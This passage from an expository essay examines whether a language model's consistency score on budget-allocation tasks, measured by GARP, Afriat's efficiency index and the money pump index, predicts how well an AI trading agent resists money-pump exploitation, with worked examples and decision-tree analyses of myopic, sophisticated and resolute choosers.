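# Does Consistency on One-Shot Budget Tasks Predict Resistance to Money Pumps?

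## Budget choices, money pumps and the inference between them

In a budget task, someone divides a fixed sum between goods at stated prices. Economists give people batches of these tasks to test whether their choices are consistent, meaning that one unchanging set of tastes could explain all of them. Researchers have recently given the same tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain, although the agent finds each trade acceptable when it is offered. Both ideas come from the theory of rational choice and concern consistency, so a high score on budget tasks could be taken as evidence that an agent will resist money pumps. Whether that inference is sound now matters in practice because companies let language models spend their users' money.

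### Preference, transitivity and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. Liking tea more than coffee is a preference, but liking tea is not.

Preferences are transitive when an agent who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Ordinary choices can violate this rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. To the shopper, box 1 differs from box 2 only in having a nicer red ball, box 2 differs from box 3 only in having a nicer green one, and box 3 differs from box 1 only in having a nicer blue one. A shopper who compares two boxes at a time and prefers the one with the nicer ball will have cyclic preferences, preferring 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and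 3 to 1.

A utility function u expresses a ranking by giving each option a number, with larger numbers for preferred options. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, but in the modern theory the ranking comes first and the numbers only represent it. No utility function fits the shopper's preferences, because u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1) would make u(1) larger than itself. So an economist who describes an agent as maximising utility may mean only that the agent's choices fit some ranking.

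In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices and dropping mental states altogether. Most economists did not go that far, but the method he started, revealed preference analysis, uses only choices. This is convenient for studying language models, because a researcher can test whether a model's answers fit a ranking without deciding whether the model wants anything.

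### What a budget task looks like, and what a money pump does

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo sets of 25 rounds in which it divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. In the risk version, the goods were two assets, A and B, and only one would pay out, with equal odds for each. A round might offer 0.8 dollars for each point in A and 0.2 dollars for each point in B. A model that put 90 points in A and 10 in B would receive either 72 dollars or 2 dollars. In other versions, the model divided points between money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

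In each round, the model could have chosen any mix that 100 points would buy, so its choice is evidence that it ranks that mix at least as high as all the others. Over 25 rounds, these rankings can agree or conflict. A set of answers fits a sensible utility function exactly when it satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and an efficiency score between 0 and 1 measures how far a set falls short.

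The design comes from experiments with people. In a large one, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) compared consistency across social groups. Their subjects divided tokens between a red account and a blue one.

Philosophers use money pumps to show that something is wrong with an agent's preferences. The usual example is an agent with cyclic preferences, such as a stamp collector who pays ten cents for each of three swaps and ends up with the stamp she started with. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a demanding standard for these arguments: an otherwise rational agent who violates the proposed requirement of rationality must, in some possible situation, end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole set-up in advance. A Dutch book is the equivalent for beliefs, a set of bets at the agent's own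 stated probabilities that loses the agent money whatever happens.

A set of budget choices that violates GARP contains a cycle, and *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) describes the profit that a hypothetical arbitrageur could take from it. This fits the usual money-pump argument, in which a flaw in preferences leads to a possible loss. It does not follow that a person whose budget choices show no measured flaw will avoid loss, so that inference needs separate support.

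Theory offers some support for inferring resistance to money pumps from consistent budget choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that agents who conform to expected utility theory, which ranks risky options by their probability-weighted utility, avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of offers, provided they use foresight. But this result applies to an agent whose preferences conform over every prospect it might face, and a budget test records only 25 choices.

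### From a model that answers to an agent that trades

On its own, a language model reads a passage, writes a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and stops. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool here is a program that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for example to search a catalogue, message a seller or pay a bill. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, and so on until the job is done.

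The model's context is the text it has so far. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the space for this text to a working memory, in which earlier turns accumulate and each output becomes part of a later input. The model's parameters normally don't change after training, so an agent carries information from one trade to the next only as text. If space runs short in a long run, a common remedy is to have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which may omit who paid what for which stamp.

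Trading therefore differs from a budget test, which is static in that each question stands alone. In the human experiment, Choi and colleagues used 25 independent rounds and had a computer pick each budget line at random. Andrews (2026) assumes, for one result in *Revealed Rationality*, that the choice in round t depends only on the prices and income in round t. The GPT-3.5 experiment fits this description slightly less well, because Chen and colleagues sent the model its 25 rounds without interruption. Still, the model's answers did not affect later prices, and it began every round with a new 100 points, whatever it had chosen before.

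In a sequential setting, inconsistency can cost an agent money because each choice affects what comes next. An agent that swaps a snowboard for a bicycle will then get offers for the bicycle, and it has less money if it paid for the swap. The seller may also adapt to the agent's choices, which randomly drawn prices don't do. A seller who sees the agent accept a five-dollar fee can ask for ten, or can remember which swaps the agent took and arrange the next ones accordingly.

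### The chain

Spelled out, the inference from budget score to safety in trade runs like this:

1. The model scores high on a set of budget tasks.
2. Therefore it has stable preferences, a single ranking that accounts for its answers and would account for further answers of the same kind.
3. Therefore it brings the same preferences to other tasks, such as haggling over a used snowboard.
4. Therefore those preferences hold over time, from the first offer to the last.
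5. Therefore no sequence of offers exists that would exploit it.

Every "therefore" adds something that the line before it does not contain.

A consistency score describes a finite list of answers. Andrews stresses that if those answers satisfy GARP, no further test of utility maximisation on them can find a violation, but he limits this guarantee to "the elicited data". Many utility functions can fit the same answers and still disagree about a bundle that no question offered. Inferring a stable preference therefore means generalising from a sample of answers to the system that produced them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends budget tests as diagnostics of a trained system but not as evidence of a stable utility function, because results vary with the prompt, model, version and domain. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is more supportive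 of the idea that preferences can be measured. When a model must answer with a single token, the paper interprets the raw scores the model gives to the possible answers as a utility index. But it also calls for diagnostics to verify that the preference is stable, and it recovers only the model's default preference before reasoning. That default may not describe an agent that deliberates for a page before each trade.

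Budget tests, as researchers usually run them, do not test whether consistency transfers to other tasks. Andrews proposes to vary the setting from groceries to retirement savings to the use of time, but he requires consistency only within each setting and within a fixed role. That is reasonable, since a person's taste for tomatoes doesn't have to match their taste for risk. The inference from budget choices to money pumps requires a narrower kind of transfer, in which the same goods and the same money should be ranked the same way in a negotiation as in a tidy question about points.

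*Money-Pump Arguments* holds the agent's preferences constant throughout the series of trades, because its arguments are meant to show that a single set of preferences is irrational. A real trader can also exploit preferences that change over time. If an agent would pay to swap A for B on Monday and pay to swap back on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, the trader collects twice, even though the agent's preferences were consistent on each day.

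Finally, even if the preferences are stable, general and lasting, the agent still has to act on them at every step. To do so, it needs some grasp of what it holds, what it has already paid and where the offers are leading. Only then does it follow that no sequence of offers can exploit it.

### Why the inference appeals

Budget tests are easy to run. Most ways of evaluating a model need somebody to supply right answers, and questions of taste have none. A consistency check compares the model's answers with one another, so, as Andrews points out, it needs no labels, ground truth or human feedback. A computer can generate any number of questions, and a model can answer thousands of them, while people tire after a few dozen rounds. Good results can also lead researchers to broad conclusions. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored above their human subjects and took this to prove its potential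 as a general tool for decision support, though they added that the consistency emerged in simple settings with particular wording.

AI agents already buy and sell on people's behalf. In December 2025, for *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave Claude agents 100 dollars each to spend for employees in its San Francisco office and let them post advertisements and haggle with one another for a week. They closed 186 deals over real possessions, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November that agents would be able to pay in shops without seeing the user's card details, at first for some subscribers in the United States. Every purchase requires a security check. This is sensible protection against a stolen account, but each trade in a money pump is acceptable when it is offered, so a check that looked at each purchase alone could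 approve all of them.

AI shopping agents handle small sums so far. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, the payment company Stripe recorded 20 million dollars in orders from AI agents, according to New York Times figures relayed by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe had processed 40 billion dollars in total, two thousand times as much. Shoppers are also wary. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. An inexpensive test that could certify an agent as safe with money would be worth a good deal to companies that want to raise that trust. It would also have some value for users, because anyone who delegates a spending decision also delegates authority to the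 model's preferences, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* observes.

### Two claims of different strength

People who accept the inference may have either of two things in mind.

The strong claim is that no trader can find a sequence of offers that exploits an agent with a high consistency score. The modest claim is that agents with higher scores have smaller losses on average. Loss here means exploitation loss, the wealth an agent actually loses over a sequence of offers beyond what a consistent agent with the same tastes would lose. By this definition, an agent that pays a high price for the snowboard because it badly wants it has not been exploited, and neither has one that buys a lottery ticket it likes and wins nothing.

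A single high-scoring agent that loses all its money to some sequence of offers would refute the strong claim. That would not refute the modest claim, which is a statistical claim about many agents and has to be tested on agents whose scores differ. The modest claim must also specify what it averages over, because a score could predict losses to a seller who makes offers at random without predicting losses to a seller who studies the agent.

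The modest claim is attractive because it has a precedent in people. Choi and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the consistency score went with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. This is an association, and household wealth depends on many things besides avoiding bad trades. But it connects a laboratory score on budget tasks to money outside the laboratory, and the modest claim is that a similar connection holds for machines.

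One study linking scores to stable preferences and another linking stable preferences to low losses would not by themselves establish the modest claim. Suppose the score correlates at 0.6 with stability, and stability correlates at 0.6 with low losses, both respectable figures in research on behaviour. The correlation between the score and low losses could then be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Determining it requires measuring the score and the losses in the same agents.

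## What a budget-task efficiency score measures

An efficiency score summarises a comparison of costs. Suppose an agent spends its whole budget in every round, and let c(t, s) be the cost, at round t's prices, of the bundle it bought in round s. Then c(t, t) is what it spent in round t. If c(t, s) ≤ c(t, t), the agent could have afforded bundle s in round t but bought bundle t. Economists call this a direct revealed preference for bundle t over bundle s. The preference is strict if c(t, s) < c(t, t), because the agent could then have bought bundle s and had money left to buy more.

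Revealed preferences also form chains. If an agent's choices reveal a preference for t over s and another for s over r, they indirectly reveal a preference for t over r, even if the agent couldn't afford r in round t. GARP requires that when choices reveal a preference for t over s, directly or through a chain, they do not also directly reveal a strict preference for s over t.

### From GARP to a number

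Suppose an agent has 100 to spend in each of two rounds. In the first round, the first good costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, and the agent buys 20 units of the first and 40 of the second, written (20, 40). In the second round, the prices are swapped and it buys (40, 20). In each round, the bundle it buys costs 100 and the other would have cost 80. The first choice therefore reveals a strict preference for (20, 40) over (40, 20), and the second reveals the opposite, so the choices violate GARP.

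GARP owes its standing to a theorem that the economist S. N. Afriat published in 1967. In the version that Andrews gives, three conditions are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u(t) and positive numbers λ(t) such that u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × [c(t, s) − c(t, t)] for every pair of rounds.
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as everything else the agent could afford in that round.

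Here u(t) is the utility of the bundle from round t, and λ(t) is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the agent in that round. In the worked case, the second condition requires u(2) − u(1) ≤ −20λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −20λ(2). Each bundle would have to be worse than the other, so no values of u and λ meet the condition.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase out of 25 can produce a fail. In 1973 Afriat proposed the efficiency score, which measures how badly a set of choices fails. Every budget is multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1 before costs are compared, so that round t reveals a preference for t over s only if c(t, s) ≤ e × c(t, t). A smaller e leaves fewer revealed preferences and so fewer contradictions. The score is the largest e at which no contradictions remain (strictly, the supremum, since that value itself may fail). In the worked case, at e =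 0.9 each budget counts as 90, and the other bundle, which costs 80, is still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 neither bundle is strictly cheaper than the reduced budget, so the contradiction disappears and the score is 0.8.

Removing one link is enough to break a cycle of preferences. The score for a cycle therefore depends only on the link where the agent would have saved the smallest share of its budget. If the choices contain several cycles, the cycle that requires the largest budget reduction to break determines the score for the whole set.

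### The money pump index and its arbitrageur

In 2011 Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed counting all the savings along a cycle. The saving in each round is what the agent spent minus what the next bundle in the cycle would have cost at the same prices. The money pump index is the sum of these savings divided by the agent's total spending over the cycle. In the worked case, the savings are (100 − 80) + (100 − 80) = 40, so the index is 40/200 = 0.2.

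The name comes from an arbitrageur who could collect the 40. At prices (1, 2), the arbitrageur sells the agent (20, 40) for 100 and buys (40, 20) on the market for 80. At prices (2, 1), the arbitrageur sells the agent (40, 20) for 100 and buys back (20, 40) for 80. The arbitrageur ends with the same goods as at the start and 40 more in cash.

The arbitrageur can do this only if it starts with a stock of goods, knows what the agent will buy at each set of prices, and can trade at both sets of prices on the same terms as the agent. A fee of 20 per round would wipe out the profit. To collect more than once, the arbitrageur also needs both sets of prices to recur and the agent to make the same choices each time. An agent that noticed the pattern could buy each bundle when it was cheap and keep the 40 for itself.

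The agent in this story pays market prices throughout. It spends 200 whether it buys from the arbitrageur or from a shop, so the 40 is a saving that it misses and someone else collects. The stamp collector, by contrast, spends her money on trades that a trader designed for her. Echenique and colleagues do not claim that such arbitrageurs exist. They call theirs a fictional character and take no side in the debate over whether real ones would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market.

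They applied the index to two years of supermarket records, from June 1991 to June 1993, for 494 households shopping at four stores in a large city in the American Midwest. The data covered fourteen categories of goods, including bacon, coffee and ice cream. Grouping purchases into four-week periods gave 26 observations per household. That allows about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they checked only cycles of two, three or four purchases. Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP at least once. The violations were mostly small, with an index centred on 6 percent of spending, or about $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213.

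The study then tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain even this much inconsistency. The records gave shelf prices, but some shoppers had used coupons. Allowing for errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, the test rejected rationality for none of the violations. The test is designed to favor that result, so the study also tried smaller assumed errors. The rejection rate reached about 5 percent only when the assumed error was cut to a fifth of its original size. When a language model takes a budget test, the experimenter sets the prices, so any violation has to come from the model's answers rather than from errors in the price data.

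### Where the two measures part

In the worked case, the index of 0.2 and the score of 0.8 add up to 1 only because the agent could have saved the same amount in both rounds. Since the score depends on the weakest link, the two measures can differ widely. Echenique and colleagues give an extreme example, shown here with round numbers. At prices (10, 0.1), the agent buys (1, 0) for 10. At prices (0.1, 10), it buys 100/101 of a unit of each good, also for 10. At prices (1, 1), it buys (100, 0) for 100. The second bundle would have cost exactly 10 in the first round, and the third would have cost exactly 10 in the second. The first bundle would have cost only 1 in the third round, where the agent spent 100.

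The choices violate GARP. They reveal a preference for the first bundle over the second and for the second over the third, but the third round reveals a strict preference for the third over the first. The first two comparisons are ties, so even a tiny reduction in the budgets removes them. The score is therefore 1, although the index for the cycle is 99/120, or 0.825.

Prices this lopsided are unusual, but the disagreement also appears in the supermarket data. The correlation between the index and how far the score fell below 1 was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases and 0.52 for cycles of four.

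Andrews proves a lemma about exact ties. Suppose the experimenter draws each round's prices independently from a continuous distribution, and income is fixed or independent of prices. Suppose also that the agent spends its whole budget, and that its choice in each round depends only on that round's prices and income. Then, with probability one, the score is 1 if and only if the choices satisfy GARP.

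Rounds t and s tie only if bundle s costs exactly the round-t budget at round-t prices. For two goods, such prices lie on a line, and a continuous distribution gives any line probability zero. Without ties, every link in a cycle that violates GARP has a ratio c(t, s)/c(t, t) below 1, because bundle s costs less than bundle t at round-t prices. Multiplying every budget by a factor between the largest of these ratios and 1 leaves the cycle intact, so the score is below 1.

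Prices rounded to one decimal place violate the first assumption, and a model that can see its earlier answers may violate the assumption about choices. The lemma also does not cover near ties. A small change to the quantities in the example would turn both ties into tiny savings, and the score would be just under 1 while the index for the cycle stayed near 0.825.

When a set of choices contains many violations, Echenique and colleagues take the mean or median of the money pump index over all of them. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, show that this average can rise when choices become more consistent. To adapt their example, suppose the worked case has a third round, in which the agent faces prices (2, 1) again and buys 33⅓ of each good. The choices now contain four violating cycles, worth 40, 20, 40 and 20, with an average of 30. Shifting the third-round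 purchase slightly towards the second good removes the two cycles worth 20 and raises the average to 40. Lanier, Polisson and Quah propose measuring what an arbitrageur would earn from the best plan available, which is 40 both before and after the shift.

### Arbitrage after a perfect score

Every link in a GARP violation is a revealed preference, so an arbitrageur who trades along the cycle never loses money in a round. Lanier and colleagues prove that choices satisfy GARP exactly when no arbitrageur can profit without losing money in at least one round. A real trader might accept a loss in one round for a larger gain in another.

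Suppose an agent buys (6, 6) for 12 at prices (1, 1), then (4, 2) for 3 at prices (0.5, 0.5). In the first round (4, 2) would have cost 6, so the agent reveals a preference for (6, 6). In the second round (6, 6) would have cost 6, more than the agent spent, so the second choice doesn't contradict the first. GARP holds and the score is 1. An arbitrageur can still make a profit. In the first round, the arbitrageur sells the agent (6, 6) for 12 and buys (4, 2) for 6, gaining 6. In the second, the arbitrageur sells the agent (4, 2) for 3 and buys (6, 6) for 6, losing 3. The net profit of 3 is 20 percent of the 15 the agent spent, the same share as in the case that scored 0.8.

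Economists call a set of choices cyclically monotone when no reshuffling of bundles between rounds yields a profit of this kind. Lanier and colleagues show that this holds if and only if the choices fit quasilinear utility, in which the agent maximises U(x) minus the cost of x. Such an agent values money at the same rate in every round. This agent could not have made both purchases above. The first would require U(6, 6) to exceed U(4, 2) by at least 6, the extra cost of the larger bundle at the first prices, but the second would require the difference to be at most 3.

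Under GARP, Afriat's inequalities allow λ, the value of another unit of money, to differ between rounds, which quasilinear utility does not. For these two purchases, the inequalities require 6λ(1) ≤ u(1) − u(2) ≤ 3λ(2), so money must be worth at least twice as much to the agent in the second round as in the first. That is quite plausible for an agent with 12 to spend when goods are expensive and only 3 when they are cheap.

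Whether the agent has lost anything then depends on who set the budgets. If an experimenter gave it 12 in one round and 3 in the next, with no way to save, it could not have moved money to the round where it would buy more. The arbitrageur's gain then reflects the difference between the budgets and is not evidence of a mistake. If the agent had 15 at the start and chose to spend 12 of it while prices were double, it has probably wasted money, though it may have had a reason to spend more then. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, discuss a similar case in which a household buys more food at higher prices because it is a festive season, and they think a test of rationality should allow for that.

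Equal budgets do not remove the problem. Imagine a buyer who has 100 to spend in every round and always wants 50 loaves of bread before buying any cakes. At prices of (1, 1) for bread and cakes, the buyer chooses (50, 50). At prices of (2, 0.4), the 50 loaves use up the budget, so the buyer chooses (50, 0). These choices satisfy GARP and seem reasonable. But buying each bundle at the other round's prices would have cost 50 + 120 = 170 instead of 200, so an arbitrageur could gain 30. The gain arises because the same budget bought much less when bread was expensive.

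Each round of a budget test gives the agent a new sum, so it never has to decide how much to keep for later offers. It could therefore score 1 and still be poor at timing its spending, which is one weakness a trader would try to exploit.

### Echenique's criticisms

By 2022, at least 70 empirical papers had used the efficiency score, and many took a score of 0.8 to mean that the consumer wasted 20 percent of their income. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2022), who had helped invent a rival measure, objects that waste implies some goal the consumer could have reached for less money. The goal can't be utility, since no utility function fits the choices. It can't be the bundles themselves either, because the score doesn't always match what the consumer could have saved on them. In one of his examples, a consumer spends 1 in each of two rounds, and the bundles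 would have cost 0.8 and 0.5 at the other round's prices. The score is 0.8, but swapping the purchases would have saved 0.7 out of 2, or 35 percent.

Polisson and Quah answer that the score has a clear meaning in terms of cost. If an agent scores 0.9, then under some well-behaved utility function it could not have saved much more than 10 percent in any round while reaching the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, it could have saved nearly 10 percent in at least one round. Echenique accepts and recommends this wording, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. On this reading, the score describes the agent's worst round under the utility function most favorable to it, rather than what the agent typically loses.

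His other main complaint matters more for the modest claim, which depends on scores ranking agents correctly. Echenique imagines consumers with two selves, a Dr Jekyll and a Mr Hyde, who take turns shopping. Hyde always spends a tenth of the budget on the first of two goods and nine tenths on the second, and Jekyll does the reverse. Over ten rounds, with a budget of 1 in each, prices alternate between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Hyde shops for Alice in every round but the last, while Bob's two selves alternate throughout. Bob's preferences are plainly less stable, yet both consumers score 0.8.

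Averaging the money pump index over pairs of rounds doesn't separate Alice and Bob either, because every violating pair has an index of 0.3. The total proposed by Lanier and colleagues does separate them. Each pair of contradictory purchases is worth 0.6 to an arbitrageur. Alice's single Jekyll purchase can belong to only one such pair at a time, so she can lose 0.6 of the 10 she spends. Bob's ten rounds form five pairs, so he can lose 3. How often an agent contradicts itself therefore matters for predicting losses, but the efficiency score doesn't measure it.

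Echenique gives another example in which the score moves the wrong way. One self buys only goods 1 and 2, and the other buys only goods 3 and 4. As each self spends more of its money on its favourite good, the distance between their spending shares grows, but the score rises from about 0.42 towards 0.5. Echenique grants that his measure of distance is arbitrary, so this example is less convincing than the Alice and Bob example. He points out, though, that the money pump index has the same problem.

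There is also no natural threshold for a good score. The economist Hal Varian once suggested 0.95, for what he called "sentimental reasons".

### Whether the budgets could catch anyone

A score also depends on the budgets an agent faces, and some budgets cannot expose an inconsistency. In the example where the agent chooses (6, 6) and (4, 2), both goods have the same price within each round, and the first budget buys twelve units in total while the second buys six. Every bundle the agent can afford in the second round is also affordable in the first, but no bundle that uses up the first budget is affordable in the second. The agent would therefore satisfy GARP whatever it chose, as long as it spent its whole budget in each round.

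In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed testing a design's power to detect inconsistency by simulating an agent that picks at random on each budget line and counting how often it violates GARP. In the worked case with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), the two budget lines cross at 33⅓ units of each good. A violation requires a first choice with less than 33⅓ of the first good and a second choice with less than 33⅓ of the second. If the agent picks uniformly along each line, each of these has a probability of one third, so a random chooser violates GARP only one time in nine. A perfect score on those two rounds would therefore be almost no evidence of consistency. Twenty-five rounds contain 300 pairs, which give a random chooser many more chances to violate GARP.

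The supermarket study shows the risk of relying on Bronars's test alone. Echenique and colleagues simulated random spending 100 times on the budgets their households had faced. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP. By Bronars's test, the data offered little chance of detecting irrationality, yet 396 real households had violated GARP on the same budgets. They explain that random behaviour can look very much like rational behaviour, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962. They would prefer to measure power against a specific model of irrational choice, but there are many ways to be irrational and no agreed model to use.

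For language models, the irrationality most relevant to trade may be a preference that changes between offers. Echenique shows that Bronars's test can fail to distinguish budgets that expose such changes from budgets that do not. His example has three goods and two selves, one that spends 98 percent of its money on the second good and one that spends 98 percent on the third. With a budget of 1 in each round, prices of (1, 1, 0.1) followed by (1, 0.1, 1) give a score of about 0.2. If the second set of prices is instead (0.1, 1, 1), the same selves produce no violation and score 1. In both tests, each round has one cheap good and two expensive ones, and the cheap good changes between rounds, so random choices are equally likely to produce a violation in either test.

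## How a money pump works in a sequence of choices

The money pump index describes past purchases. In an actual money pump, however, the agent can refuse each offer, so its losses depend on how it makes decisions as well as on what it prefers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money-pump argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, in which the victim, Mr. S., has cyclic preferences over three academic jobs.

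*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a more everyday example. Cup A holds coffee with one lump of sugar, cup B has two lumps and cup C has three. The drinker can't taste a difference of one lump and wants less sugar when two cups taste the same, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they like sweeter coffee, so they prefer C to A.

### Three ways through the same offers

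Suppose an agent with these preferences holds A. A seller offers C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B, and charges a fee of 1 for each swap. If the agent refuses a swap, the seller leaves. C−1 means having C after paying one fee, and so on. The fees are too small to change the agent's mind, so it prefers C−1 to A, B−2 to C−1, and A−3 to B−2. It also prefers A to A−3, because A−3 is A with less money.

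A decision tree shows the agent's possible paths. Each node is a choice, with one branch for accepting and one for refusing. This tree has three nodes and four outcomes: A, C−1, B−2 and A−3.

A myopic chooser judges each offer as if it were the only one. It prefers the seller's offer each time, so it accepts three times and ends with A−3.

A sophisticated chooser knows all three offers in advance and works back from the last one, a method called backward induction. At the third node it would accept, because it prefers A−3 to B−2. Accepting at the second node would therefore lead to A−3, while refusing would leave it with C−1. It would refuse, because it likes C more than A and would have paid less for it. Accepting at the first node therefore leads to C−1, which it prefers to A, so it pays one fee for C and stops trading.

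A sophisticated chooser correctly predicts where its first trade will lead, and makes that trade only if it prefers the result to what it already has. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that this protects the chooser from the money pump however many items the cycle contains and however many rounds the seller plans.

A resolute chooser compares the four outcomes at the start, picks a path to one of them, and keeps to it even if a later offer is tempting. With cyclic preferences, no outcome is best, because for each one there is another that the agent prefers. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a rule that excludes an outcome only if some alternative beats both it and everything it beats. Here the rule excludes only A−3, because A beats A−3 and also beats B−2, the only outcome that A−3 beats. A resolute chooser who follows this rule may plan to keep A or to stop at C−1 or B−2, but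 will not pay three fees to get A back.

Planning alone is not enough to resist a money pump. An agent that plans but reconsiders at every node might set out to get B, accept two swaps, and then accept the third because its only remaining options are B−2 and A−3. A resolute chooser also needs an outcome it finds acceptable. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious when no such outcome exists, and a resolute agent with a vicious cycle has no plan to keep to.

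### How a seller can exploit foresight

In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a persistent seller can exploit a sophisticated chooser. His version has three stages. If the agent refuses a swap, the seller offers it again at the next stage. An agent that refuses three times keeps A.

At the last stage the agent accepts whatever the seller offers, because no more offers follow. At the second stage, accepting therefore takes the agent one swap further round the cycle than refusing would, which it always prefers. If it holds C−1, for example, it expects to end with A−3 if it accepts and B−2 if it refuses, so it accepts. At the first stage, accepting also leads to A−3 and refusing to B−2, so it accepts again and ends up paying three fees. It would rather have kept A and paid nothing, but it can't rely on itself to refuse all three offers. Rabinowicz proves the same result for any number of stages, as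 long as the fees are too small in total to reverse a preference.

The proof assumes that the agent would still trust its future rationality after making an irrational choice. This is questionable, because an agent that has irrationally refused the first offer has some reason to doubt that it will choose rationally next. For a similar pump, *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that if the agent expects to make certain mistakes after accepting the first offer, refusing that offer becomes rational. Accepting it is then a mistake too, so the agent expects further mistakes only after a first one. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed further pumps to avoid this assumption.

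In the version that *Money-Pump Arguments* favours, the seller asks for money first. The agent can pay 1 to keep A and receive no further offers. If it refuses, the seller offers to swap B for A at no charge, and if it refuses that too, the seller offers to swap C for A at no charge. Working backwards again, we find that the agent would take C at the last node. At the second node, refusing B would therefore lead to C, so it would take B. At the first node, refusing to pay would lead to B, and the agent prefers A−1 to B. It therefore pays 1 to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

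This argument needs the agent to trust itself only at nodes it can reach without a mistake. Suppose it could reach all three nodes that way. It could then count on taking C at the third, so refusing B at the second would be a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose it could reach only the first two that way. It could then count on taking B at the second, so refusing to pay at the first would be a mistake, which is again a contradiction. The agent therefore can't reach even the second node without a mistake, which means that refusing to pay at the first is a mistake. If the agent's preferences stay the same when its wealth changes slightly, a longer version of the scheme can make it pay over a million dollars at the first node.

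A myopic chooser pays nothing here. It sees no reason to pay for A, refuses B because it prefers A, and then accepts C for free. A seller therefore has to know how the agent reasons, as well as what it prefers, to choose a tree that works.

| Chooser | Seller leaves after a refusal | Seller repeats refused offers | Seller asks for money first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A−3 | A−3 | C |
| Sophisticated | C−1 | A−3 | A−1 |
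| Resolute | A, C−1 or B−2 | A, C−1 or B−2 | A, B or C |

### Whether an agent may look back

The pumps that exploit foresight depend on a principle that *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from the current node. An agent that follows this principle ignores any earlier chance it had to keep A for free. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions the standard argument and finds such assumptions very restrictive. An agent that remembers giving up A could refuse to buy it back.

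*Money-Pump Arguments* defends the principle against resolute choice. An agent that keeps to its plan while preferring to deviate chooses against its own preferences. If making the plan changes its preferences, it escapes the pump only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which are the fault the argument was meant to expose. Rabinowicz is more lenient: he sees resoluteness as a kind of self-control that people have in varying degrees, which is desirable but not rationally required.

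Their disagreement is about whether an exploitable agent is irrational, but exploitation loss depends only on what the agent does. If a shopping agent's instructions forbid it to buy back anything it has traded away, it will refuse the last swap in the original pump. This rule limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. An agent that couldn't foresee the later offers would still accept C and then B, paying two fees and ending up with a cup it likes less than the one it started with. The rule also works only while the agent has a record of its earlier trades, which the summary of a long conversation may leave out.

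### Pumps against incomplete preferences

So far the agent has been able to rank any two options, but many agents can't. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither because they are indifferent, in which case adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

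*Why Not Subagents?* uses pizza toppings to show why no utility function can represent such preferences. Suppose a customer prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, so those two would also have equal utility, even though the customer prefers pepperoni.

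Let A be the egg and B the album, and suppose the agent holds A. The seller offers B for A, then A−1 (the egg minus a payment of 1) for B. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept the first swap. It doesn't prefer B to A−1 either, so it may accept the second, and it would then have paid 1 to get its own egg back. But its preferences don't compel it to accept either swap. It might stop at B, in which case the seller has exchanged an album for an egg. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes this scheme as an implausible way to exploit anyone.

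To force a loss, Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution. An agent should avoid a branch that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. The seller then makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay 1 and keep A.
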